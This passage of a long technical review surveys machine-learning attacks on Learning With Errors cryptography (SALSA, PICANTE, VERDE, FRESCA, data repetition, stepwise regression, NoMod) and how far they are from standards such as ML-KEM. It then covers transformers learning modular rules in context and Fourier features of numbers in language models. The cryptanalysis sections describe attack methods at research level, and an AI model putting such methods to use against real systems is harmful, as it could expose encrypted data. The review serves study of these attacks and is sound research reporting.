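| (3, 11, 5) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 9 |
| (12, 4, 9) | 21 + 0 = 21 | 4 |
| (6, 15, 2) | 8 − 1 = 7 | 7 |
| (14, 7, 16) | 30 + 1 = 31 | 14 |
| (2, 9, 13) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 15 |
| (10, 1, 11) | 21 − 1 = 20 | 3 |

Linear regression on the middle column gives (0.96, 0.00, 1.05), which rounds to the secret, (1, 0, 1). On the last column it gives (−0.46, 0.57, 0.87), which rounds to (0, 1, 1). More samples would not fix this, because b is uncorrelated with each entry of a when a secret has at least two 1s, so the coefficients of a regression with an intercept tend towards zero. Without the noise, an attacker could solve the equations modulo 17, so the difficulty comes from the noise and wrapping together.

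A guess at the secret s is easy to check by subtracting a·s. The right secret leaves only the errors, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 and −1, while the wrong guess (0, 1, 1) leaves −7, 8, 7, 8, −7 and 8. There are only eight possible secrets with three binary entries, but more than 10²² with 256 entries, 14 of them 1s.

### From SALSA to FRESCA

Wenger and colleagues' attack, SALSA, trains a transformer to predict b from a for one fixed secret. SALSA can start looking for the secret once only 30% of predictions fall within a tenth of q of the right answer, compared with 20% by chance. One way to recover the secret is to add about q/2 to a single entry of a. The prediction should move by about q/2 if the matching secret entry is 1 and barely move if it is 0.

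SALSA was a proof of concept. According to *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the largest secrets it recovered had 128 entries, three of them 1s, which leaves only 341,376 possibilities to try. SALSA also needed millions of intercepted samples with the same secret, which is unrealistic.

PICANTE (2023) needed only 4n intercepted samples. It combined them into millions of new ones and used lattice reduction, a standard cryptanalytic technique, to find combinations with small entries. In the example above, subtracting the third sample from the first gives a = (−3, −4, 3) and b = 2. The secret is unchanged, and the smaller entries make the product less likely to wrap, but the error grows from 1 to 2. VERDE (2023) improved the reduction and the recovery step, and extended the attack to ternary secrets (entries of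 −1, 0 and 1) and other small secrets.

Stevens, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA FRESCA*, changed how the network receives numbers. Earlier versions split each number into two tokens, because a modulus of 2⁴¹ is far too large for one-hot encoding. FRESCA's angular embedding represents a residue a by a point on a circle:

$$a\mapsto\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{q},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{q}\right)$$

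Networks trained on small moduli learn such circles during training, while FRESCA builds one into its network with an angular embedding. The embedding halved the input length and made training 2.4 times faster. On the same hard data sets, FRESCA recovered 16 secrets with the angular embedding and two with the old encoding. A faster lattice reduction method cut the computation for that step by a factor of 25. Pre-training on 150 other secrets reduced the average number of samples needed from 1.7 million to 409,000, although recovery then took longer.

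| Attack | Entries in the secret | Modulus | Most 1s recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICANTE | 256 | 2²³ | 31 |
| PICANTE | 350 | 2³² | 60 |
| VERDE | 512 | 2⁴¹ | 63 |
| FRESCA | 512 | 2⁴¹ | 66 |
| FRESCA | 1,024 | 2⁵⁰ | 13 |

A larger modulus makes these attacks easier, because it leaves more room to shrink the entries before the growing error drowns the signal.

The progress came mostly from avoiding modular arithmetic. Stevens and colleagues found that secrets were much more likely to be recovered when a large share of the products a·s stayed within q/2 of zero and so never wrapped around the modulus. They concluded that the models were not yet learning modular arithmetic. Larger networks didn't help. One with 1.3 million weights recovered 23% of a set of secrets, and one with 27 million recovered 24%.

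### Adding 128 numbers

Saxena and colleagues first studied modular addition separately from LWE, training small transformers with angular embeddings to add N random numbers modulo q. The networks learned nothing from uniformly random training data, but with two changes they learned to add as many as 128 numbers.

The more important change was to put many zeros in the training data. A sum with one nonzero term equals that term, and sums with two or three are only slightly harder. Among 16 random residues modulo 257, on average only 0.06 are zero, so random training data almost never includes such easy cases. Saxena and colleagues drew the number of zeros in each example from a distribution that favours small numbers but still gives some very sparse examples, then placed the zeros at random. They tested only on uniformly random inputs.

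Anyone copying the method should check the distribution, because the printed formula favours sparse examples while the text says the opposite. The formula makes the probability of z zeros proportional to 1/√(N − z + 1). The paper reports a divergence of 25.2 between the training and test data for 16 terms modulo 257. That figure matches a probability proportional to 1/√(z + 1), which gives about six zeros on average, whereas the printed formula would give a divergence of about 47.

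The other change was to the loss. The network outputs a point in the plane, and the squared distance to the right point on the circle is 1 + r² − 2r cos δ, where r is the output's distance from the centre and δ is the angle between the two points. Before the network has learned anything, the cosine averages to zero, so training pulls the output towards the centre. There the loss is the same for every answer and gives the network no reason to prefer one angle to another. Saxena and colleagues therefore added a penalty that is infinite at the centre and smallest on the circle:

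$$\alpha\left(r^2+\frac1{r^2}\right)$$

With this penalty, a network that has learned nothing about the task minimizes its expected loss by placing its outputs at a distance r = (α/(1 + α))^(1/4) from the centre, which is 0.1 for the paper's usual setting of α = 0.0001. The penalty therefore keeps the outputs away from the centre, but doesn't put them on the circle.

| Terms | Modulo 257 | Modulo 3,329 | Modulo 42,899 | Modulo 974,269 |
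|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 98.9% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| 128 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% |

These scores count a prediction as right if it is within 0.5% of q. That allows an error of up to 1 modulo 257 and up to 4,871 modulo 974,269. At the larger modulus, the network has therefore learned roughly where the sum lies on the circle, but not necessarily how to compute the exact residue. The paper compares its results with earlier networks that added at most six numbers with moduli up to 1,000, but most of those had to give the exact answer. Approximate answers are still useful for LWE, where noise rules out exact predictions.

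Training used 100 million examples, ten million of them distinct, and took about three hours on one GPU. Each network became accurate on sparse sums before full sums. Filling the inputs with a fixed number other than zero worked about as well. Training on easy examples first and then on the whole data set was less reliable and averaged 85.1% for 128 terms modulo 257, compared with 95.8% for the fixed mixture.

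The new data mixture accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With it, networks learned 16-term and 32-term sums almost as well without the penalty as with it, while uniform data gave 1.2–1.3% accuracy, about chance, regardless of the number of terms. Varying the problem length, a similar idea, also helped networks learn the parity of 256 bits, raising accuracy from 50.2% to 99.4%.

Multiplication did not scale in the same way. Networks multiplied 16 numbers modulo 257 with 98% accuracy, counting errors of up to 1% of q as correct, but were close to chance modulo 3,329. The angular embedding turns addition of residues into rotation, which doesn't help with products, and the multiplication networks used ordinary token embeddings instead.

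For LWE, Saxena and colleagues recovered 64-entry secrets with up to six 1s, twice as many 1s as earlier networks had managed without lattice reduction. Between 15% and 20% of runs succeeded with the penalty, and none succeeded without it. The experiments left out the noise, so they test what the network can learn but are not yet an attack, since Gaussian elimination would have found these secrets immediately.

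### Repeating the data

Alfarano and colleagues added the noise back. Without applying lattice reduction to the samples, they recovered secrets with 64 entries and six 1s by training on 50 million samples, each repeated 20 times. Using the same number of samples once each, they recovered secrets with at most four 1s.

Repetition also helped on lattice-reduced samples. Reduction shrinks the entries unevenly, leaving the first ones almost as large as before. Nolte and colleagues called these entries "cruel" and the rest "cool". Earlier networks could find a secret only if it had at most three 1s in cruel positions, but Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with up to eight.

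The attack finds the cruel entries first, using the trained network to rank them and then testing 15,000 combinations. Subtracting their contribution leaves a problem with little wrapping, which linear regression should solve unless many cool entries are 1s, because then some wrapping remains. Stepwise regression handles this case by repeatedly fitting the regression, setting the secret entry with the smallest coefficient to zero and removing it. Once most of the remaining entries are probably 1s, the method alternates between removing zeros and removing 1s. In a test with known cruel entries and 45 cool 1s, ordinary regression recovered none of 20 secrets and the alternating version recovered 18.

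| Entries | Modulus | Cruel entries | Most 1s, Alfarano and colleagues | Best earlier network | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹² | 143 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 2²⁰ | 34 | 70 | 33 | – |
| 512 | 2²⁸ | 224 | 12 | – | 12 |
| 512 | 2⁴¹ | 46 | 75 | 66 | 60 |

(Alfarano and colleagues list VERDE's 63 as the best earlier result in the last row, omitting FRESCA's 66.) The largest number of 1s can be misleading, because a dense secret may happen to have few 1s in cruel positions. The success rate over all secrets with a given number of 1s is more informative. For 512 entries and 63 1s, Alfarano and colleagues estimate that this rate rose from 15% with VERDE to 91%.

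They also measured how many guesses they needed to find the cruel entries of one secret with 70 ones. Doubling the total number of training examples divided the number of guesses by about 1.6 when each sample appeared once, and by about 3.9 when each appeared 50 times. Larger networks again made no difference. One secret is weak evidence for a scaling law, but other work also found that repetition helps. Charton and Kempe found that transformers learned multiplication modulo 67 from a small, repeated data set but usually not from a large one used once.

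Lattice reduction to prepare data for the experiments took about 42 million processor hours, nearly all of them for one setting. Synthetic samples with the same spread of entries took about 1,000 processor hours and gave similar recovery rates, so researchers can study the learning problem without most of that computation. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) also released five data sets of reduced samples in *TAPAS*. One has 400 million samples with 256 entries each, and the others have 40 million samples each, with 512 or 1,024 entries per sample.

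### Comparison with other attacks

Classical attacks use lattice reduction to look for an unusually short vector that reveals the secret. The TAPAS paper cites a 2025 benchmark by an overlapping group of researchers. In that benchmark, AI attacks matched or outperformed classical ones in weakened settings with realistic dimensions and moduli but sparse secrets.

Whether AI is ahead partly depends on what counts as AI. The Cool and Cruel attack tries all combinations of the cruel entries and finds the rest by linear regression. The TAPAS paper counts it as an AI attack because of the regression, while Alfarano and colleagues count it as a non-AI attack. It ties with their transformer in one of the three settings where they compare the two.

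*NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) replaces the transformer with a linear model. After lattice reduction, it treats samples that wrapped as outliers and fits the model so that outliers have little influence. In the example with q = 17, the three wrapped samples differ from a·s by 16 to 18, while the others differ by at most 1. The method recovered binary secrets with 350 entries, and its fitted coefficients directly estimate the secret. This supports the view that reduction accounts for much of the success of these attacks and that a network can benefit from reduction without learning modular arithmetic.

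### How far away the standards are

ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that was formerly called Kyber, uses the 12-bit modulus 3,329. In its smallest version, the secret has 512 entries between −3 and 3, of which about 350 (69%) are nonzero on average. For a 12-bit modulus, Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with up to 14 nonzero entries out of 256.

The small modulus also makes preprocessing much less effective. In the TAPAS data sets with 512 entries, lattice reduction shrank the spread of the samples by 60% for a 41-bit modulus but by only 10% for a 12-bit one. Bassotto and colleagues recovered only sparse secrets in settings modelled on Kyber. Stevens and colleagues state that their attack does not threaten the standardised systems.

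Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is closer to the range of these attacks because some implementations use sparse secrets for speed. Stevens and colleagues mention proposals for secrets with 1,024 entries, as few as 64 of them nonzero. At that length, they recovered secrets with up to 13 nonzero entries, using a larger modulus, which makes the problem easier.

The most serious recent result came from mathematics, not from networks trained on samples. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use lattices of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed, gives the running time as

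$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\log n}$$

where n is now the size of each structured component and k is the number of components. For fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k to increase security. CIRG estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than the best earlier attacks.

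Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind that plain LWE uses. CIRG regards its other results as evidence in favour of unstructured systems, but it expects improvements to the new algorithm. It also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major standards.

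Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that no practical attack exists and advises users of the standards to change nothing for now. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found other weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they have not described them publicly. They say these weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

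## Testing whether a model can infer a new modular rule from examples in its prompt

Most of the networks described so far learned one fixed rule, which training stored in their weights. In in-context learning, a model works out the rule from examples in its prompt, and its weights do not change. Researchers test this in modular arithmetic with the family

$$z = ax + by \bmod p$$

Each pair (a, b) defines one rule. A prompt contains example triples (x, y, z), followed by an x and a y whose z is missing. The prompt does not include a or b.

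### Solving a prompt by hand

In the modulo 7 prompt "1 2 6, 4 1 ?", the query (4, 1) is 4 times the example (1, 2), because 4 × 2 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. Multiplying both inputs by 4 also multiplies the answer by 4, whatever a and b are, so the missing answer is 4 × 6 = 24, which is 3 modulo 7.

This method doesn't identify the rule. The example leaves seven of the 49 rules possible, and they agree only on multiples of (1, 2).

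If we add a second example, "2 5 3", and change the query to (4, 2), the query is not a multiple of either example. Twice the first example plus the second has inputs (4, 9), which is (4, 2) modulo 7. The answer is therefore 2 × 6 + 3 = 15, or 1 modulo 7. The hidden rule, 3x + 5y, gives the same result.

For a prime modulus, two examples determine the rule exactly when

$$x_1y_2 - x_2y_1 \neq 0 \bmod p$$

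Two examples are enough to identify the rule if neither pair of inputs is a multiple of the other. Modulo 29, two random examples meet this condition about 96% of the time, so a perfect solver would rarely need more than two or three.

### Seen and unseen rules

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on this family modulo 29, which has 841 rules and 841 possible inputs. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues of earlier sections.) Their models had two, four or six layers and trained for 200,000 steps with a weight decay of 2. Each prompt held up to 32 examples, and the loss counted only the predictions of z.

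They held out some of the rules and some of the inputs, which gives four kinds of test prompt. Counting accuracy above 75% as success, they found four outcomes, depending on how many rules and inputs the model trained on:

| Outcome | Seen rules, seen inputs | Seen rules, unseen inputs | Unseen rules, seen inputs | Unseen rules, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Yes | No | No | No |
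| In-distribution generalisation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six-block models began to solve unseen rules when they trained on at least 256 rules, about 30% of the total, while their accuracy on the training prompts fell. He et al. suggest that a model with few rules to learn stores them as a list and picks the one that fits the prompt, but has to find a general method when the list becomes too long to store. With the larger moduli 37 and 47, six-block models needed more training rules.

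Models needed at least two blocks to solve unseen rules. Two-block models went straight from memorising to solving unseen rules, without first generalising in-distribution, but were less accurate than deeper models.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with six-block models and four seeds. Accuracy on unseen rules again became high at 256 training rules, provided the inputs had been used in training. When the inputs were also new, success depended on the training method and the share of inputs used for training. Qchohi and Rossi also sampled several plausible sets of weights for each model and measured how much their predictions disagreed. The disagreement fell sharply at 256 rules, so it could help detect generalisation when the right answers are not available. Their mathematical explanation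 covers only a much simpler linear model.

### Why the choice of training rules matters

At first, He and colleagues could not get their models to learn many rules at once. The loss typically stuck at around 3.0, while guessing uniformly among 29 answers gives 3.37. They made two changes:

- They chose the training rules in sets of four that form a rectangle: (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂), (a₂, b₁) and (a₂, b₂). Each rule then shares a coefficient with two others, which they thought would make it easier to learn.
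- They gave every rule the same number of prompts in each batch and used the same inputs for all the rules. Without this, they could not make the models train.

With 256 training rules, nearly every value of a and of b appears many times, so the test usually measures how the model handles a new pairing of familiar coefficients.

### Learning the general method, then losing it

In a six-block model trained on 256 rules, accuracy on unseen rules rose and then fell as training continued. With 512 rules, accuracy stayed high. He and colleagues saw the same loss in some four-block runs, but not when they used more rules or more inputs. The 256-rule threshold for six blocks therefore holds only if training stops early. The paper's charts also show the best of three seeds. Anyone who uses accuracy on unseen rules to decide when to stop training should keep a separate set of rules for the final test.

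Training rewards memorising the list of rules, which helps explain the decline. Suppose a prompt contains one example and the query is not a multiple of it. A solver that allows for every possible rule can only guess, with a 1 in 29 chance of being right. Of 256 memorised rules, only nine or ten usually fit the example, so a model that has memorised them can be right at least one time in nine. On an unseen rule, the same strategy gives confident wrong answers. This is consistent with the jump in loss that He and colleagues saw after one example in models that had memorised their rules.

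It is harder to explain why the general method appears first. He et al. suggest that two circuits compete. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) argues that training first finds a simpler, less accurate general solution and later replaces it with a more complex, more accurate memorising one. The number of training rules matters in other tasks too. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models memorise immediately when trained on few rules, generalise temporarily with a moderate number, and often keep generalising with many.

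Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose an explanation without competing circuits, in which the general solution is a partly learned version of the memorising one. They study rules of the form y = β·x with real numbers, using a kernel method whose features never change. As the number of training prompts grows, the method learns polynomial terms of increasing degree. It first learns the average training rule. By degree three, it approximates ordinary regression on the examples in the prompt, which works for any rule. Higher-degree terms then move its predictions towards the nearest training rule.

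Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by changing the higher-order statistics of the training rules while keeping the number of rules fixed. But the theory may not carry over to modular arithmetic, because it relies on numbers whose size is meaningful. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel that treats all residues as arbitrary symbols learns modular addition very inefficiently.

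### Evidence for scaling and combining

To find out which method their models used, He and colleagues fixed the examples in a prompt and ran all 841 possible queries. With one example, the two-block and four-block models correctly answered queries that were multiples of that example, as expected if they scale it. With about ten examples, the four-block model was right almost everywhere, so it must have been combining examples. The two-block model still relied on scaling, which limits it severely because a random query is a multiple of at least one example only 29% of the time with ten examples and 65% of the time with 31.

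The attention heads fit this account. In the two-block model, one head in the first block attends only to the current number and the two before it, a span of one example. He and colleagues projected its output for every (x, y) onto the two directions with the most variance. The points formed a circle of 28 smaller circles, with zero at the centre. The numbers were ordered by their exponents as powers of 27, which generates all the nonzero residues modulo 29. This ordering suits scaling because it turns multiplication into addition. A head in the second block attends to earlier examples, and its circles change with the rule. In models trained on too few rules to solve unseen ones, the heads were much less regular.

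Comparing the internal vectors shows the change of method. In the four-block model's third block, queries with the same ratio y/x had similar vectors. With two examples in the prompt, the last block produced nearly identical vectors for all queries except those whose ratio matched that of an example. With more examples, it produced similar vectors for queries with the same answer, ax + by.

In long prompts, the four-block model tolerated wrong answers in about 40% of the examples, which suggests that it pools information from many examples. Wrong answers easily disrupted the two-block model.

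The evidence is weakest for the addition step. He and colleagues found no clear sign of it in the neurons, whereas networks trained on ordinary modular addition have recognizable Fourier features. The two directions that show the circles also hold only about 40% of the variance in the first head and 20% in the second. Removing the circles and checking whether accuracy falls would be a stronger test than showing that they exist.

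### Solving unseen rules by other routes

A model can get the right answers for unseen rules without solving for their coefficients. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is a times the previous one plus c, modulo m. In their test sequences modulo 2048, the first three numbers always determine a and c, so a perfect solver would get the fourth right, but the models needed far more numbers. The last binary digit in these sequences alternates, the second-to-last repeats every four steps, and so on. A one-block model copied the final digits from earlier in the sequence and worked out the rest, and its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and later powers of two.

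One block was enough for unseen a and c with a fixed modulus, so the two-block minimum that He and colleagues found is specific to their task. For unseen moduli, Tao and colleagues needed at least three blocks. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extends the work to more complicated generators. For these generators, the required prompt length grew roughly with the square root of the modulus, and models learned large moduli only after training on smaller ones.

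In these experiments, a symbol such as 5 always means the same number. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) made letters stand for different group elements in each prompt, so the model could not rely on fixed meanings. Each prompt contains up to 200 facts such as "ab = c" from one or more groups. The researchers trained a four-block transformer on cyclic groups of order 3 to 10 and on the symmetry groups of the triangle, square and pentagon.

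The model was nearly perfect even when neither the queried product nor its reverse appeared in the prompt, and it did equally well on unseen groups of order 8. The researchers found no circles. Instead, the model used methods that work with arbitrary symbols:

- It copied answers from earlier facts, including facts with the two letters reversed, mostly with a single attention head.
- It recognised the identity element and answered with the other letter.
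- It listed the elements of the group and crossed out those already used in the same row or column of the table, as in a Sudoku.

One part of the model's internal state seemed to hold the list of elements. When Todd and colleagues copied that part from one prompt to another, the answer changed as predicted 99.8% of the time.

The model was much worse at chaining facts through associativity, with about 60% accuracy on prompts built to test it. In other versions, accuracy on these prompts ranged from 52% to 86%, while overall accuracy was usually above 98%. Associativity distinguishes group tables from other Latin squares with an identity element, so high accuracy on new groups does not show that a model has learned what makes them groups. Accuracy was lower on Latin squares that are not groups, and it collapsed on arbitrary tables, where the visible entries give no information about the missing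 ones.

### What counts as composition

The four-block model in He et al. combines examples, since it answers queries that no single example is enough to answer. He et al. describe their results as skill composition, but they did not show that the model had learned multiplication and addition as separate skills and then combined them, and accuracy on new pairs of coefficients cannot show this.

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained models on the function b^(aˣ) modulo 59. Some models saw examples of aˣ and bˣ in the prompt before examples of the combined function. Others also trained on aˣ and bˣ, but never in the same prompt as the combined function. Both kinds reached high accuracy on unseen pairs (a, b), but a linear readout could recover the intermediate value aˣ (modulo 58, as the exponent requires)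 much better from the first kind. When the first kind were given examples of aˣ and bˣ with the wrong a and b, they failed on the combined function, as expected if they were using those examples to compute it. Models trained with more combined examples per prompt regained a little accuracy, so they seem to have mixed this strategy with the second kind's.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a model can reuse a skill. Their two-block transformer reads prompts such as "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19" and adds modulo 59. They held out about 30% of the addition pairs from training, whether written with numbers or variables, and allowed some variables on only one side of the sum. The model scored 99.4% on the held-out pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions. It used attention to look up the variables' values, then added them with the same neurons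 it used for plain numbers. Those neurons and the weights around them, run on their own, got 99.94% of all sums right. The detailed analysis covers one training run.

Models learn to compose operations much more easily when the intermediate steps are written out. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), models trained on a few hundred sequences of additions and multiplications handled a family of more than 33 million such sequences. The training data gave each intermediate result, however, so the models did not have to work out how to divide up the task.

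Researchers can also test whether a model merely interpolates between similar rules. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on real-valued linear rules whose coefficient vectors lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When this angle was at most about 120 degrees, the models worked well only on rules inside the training region. When it was larger, they worked on rules in every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction.

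Residues have no such distance, but He and colleagues' task allows a similar test. The rule 6x + 6y always gives 6 times the answer of x + y, so a model that knows one rule could solve the other by rescaling. The 840 nonzero rules modulo 29 form 30 families of 28 rules that are multiples of one another. A random choice of 256 training rules almost certainly includes some from every family. Holding out whole families would rule out this shortcut, and holding out every rule with a particular value of a would test unfamiliar coefficients.

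## Checking whether a finding holds for natural data and language models

Papers on modular arithmetic and finite groups often suggest that their findings apply to larger systems. Showing that language models learn the same features requires finding those features in the models and altering them. Showing that generalisation comes late requires tracking it through a realistic training run. Claims about training settings and architectures require repeating the same comparison on natural data. So far, the claim about features has the most support. Language models do represent numbers with periodic features, though they use them differently from networks trained on modular addition. There is much less evidence for delayed generalisation in language models.

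### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to add two numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly. They converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and took the Fourier transform of those scores. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

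Waves with long periods favoured answers of about the right size, and waves with short periods identified remainders. For 15 + 93, the answer is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so it must end in 8. If the long-period waves place it between 104 and 112, it must be 108.

To check that the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out those with periods either above or below about 10. They did this in the attention layers, the feedforward layers (small networks that process each position separately), or both.

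| Waves removed | From attention | From feedforward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without long waves in the feedforward layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found similar periods in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this, they changed the first number in a GPT-J prompt and inserted the fitted helix point for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the whole original vector and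 3.1 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

The helix did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. On these tasks, principal component analysis, a general-purpose fit, recovered more of the effect, so the models' number vectors probably contain other useful structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock algorithm. Their main evidence is that the vectors at the final position closely fit the helix for a + b, which shows how the models represent the answer. But the clock and pizza algorithms both produce waves in a + b, so the fit alone cannot show how the models compute the answer.

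### Where the two kinds of addition part company

In addition modulo a prime, no particular frequency is special, so networks trained from different seeds learn different ones. Ordinary sums have a magnitude, and writing them in base 10 makes periods 2, 5 and 10 special.

The features also have a different origin in language models. A transformer trained from scratch on modular addition develops waves, but when Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on ordinary addition, it developed none. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five seeds when given frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

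Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Convergent Evolution* why ordinary addition only sometimes produces these features. Their tokenizer turns each number up to 999 into one token and splits longer numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 2,750 and 1,600, a model has to find the last block of the sum by adding 750 and 600 modulo 1,000, which gives 350. Transformers trained on sums of up to nine digits developed clear waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 with either of two optimizers. When every sum fitted into one token, the task did not require modular addition, and the features varied with the optimizer and seed.

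The result also depends on the base. After training on addition in base 15, a linear readout could recover remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from the embeddings. In base 16, which is not a product of smaller coprime numbers, the readouts did no better than chance.

### A spectrum is not enough

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including old word embeddings. The spikes also appeared without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

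A representation can have a spectral spike at period 2 and still not separate odd numbers from even ones. If each even number n is represented by n/2 and each odd number by (n + 1)/2, the sequence is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. It rises at every other step, so its spectrum has a spike at period 2. But 1 and 2 have the same value, as do 3 and 4, so no cut-off separates odd from even. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear readout of remainders requires power at the matching frequencies, but that no amount of such power guarantees that a linear readout exists.

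They tested this by training models with about 300 million weights on the same ten billion tokens of text. They scored linear readouts on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Model or training data | Score modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, ordinary text | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network), ordinary text | About 0 |
| Transformer, number sequences swapped between texts | 29 |
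| Transformer, each number replaced at random according to its frequency | About 0 |

All five had the spikes, and the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer trained on the same text. The good readouts came from learning which words and other numbers appear near each number. Even the best models were near chance for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9, so they had not learned a general set of modular features.

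Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for interpretability research in general, where it is often unclear what one can conclude from finding information inside a network. Fu and colleagues criticize Nanda and colleagues, among others, for inferring modular structure from spectra. That criticism seems too broad, because Nanda's group also removed the frequencies and measured the effect on the network's performance.

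### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, even though it arranges the months in a circle. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The result matters because months and weekdays look like the best place to find modular addition in a language model.

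They located the part of the model's internal state that holds the result and copied it between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from a month question to a sum, the model gave the number before wrapping (for example, 14 rather than 2), or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The copied states for 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both stand for March.

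The waves had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, with no sign of 12. Readouts trained only on sums could steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the changes had to be ten times the natural strength. In layer 18, 28 neurons computed the sums for all the tasks. The circle of months appeared at the position of the month's name, but it did not reliably appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had added the numbers.

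A researcher who saw only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm. This evidence comes from one model, and others may behave differently.

### Delay on images, reviews and molecules

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made the first broad attempt to produce grokking on natural data. They explain the delay by the weight norm. In their account, training loss is low at any norm above a certain size, so its graph looks like an L. Test loss is lowest near one particular norm, w_c, and rises on both sides, like a U. A network that starts at a larger norm w₀ fits the training set quickly, and weight decay γ then slowly shrinks its weights towards w_c. This takes a time of about

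$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

Standard initial weights are usually no larger than w_c, which would explain why grokking is rare in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarged the initial weights and used small training sets to produce grokking.

| Task | Training examples | Initial weights multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | 9 in the timing runs | Test accuracy rose well after the network fitted the training set |
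| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise at around 1,000 |
| A property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 | Test loss fell sharply at around 10,000 steps, without weight decay |

Grokking did not occur on the reviews or molecules with standard initial weights, or on the digits with standard initial weights and the full training set. The improvement on reviews was also less sudden than on algorithmic tasks.

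Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each task depends on learning a new representation. They blended the digit images with ideal inputs, in which every pixel equals the label, and found that test loss hardly depended on the blend, so the raw pixels were already good enough. For addition, test accuracy is at chance with random embeddings and reaches 100% with good ones. They saw no clear grokking in language models. They suggested that the best representation of language may be much messier, and that a pretrained model does not have to learn its representation from scratch for a new task.

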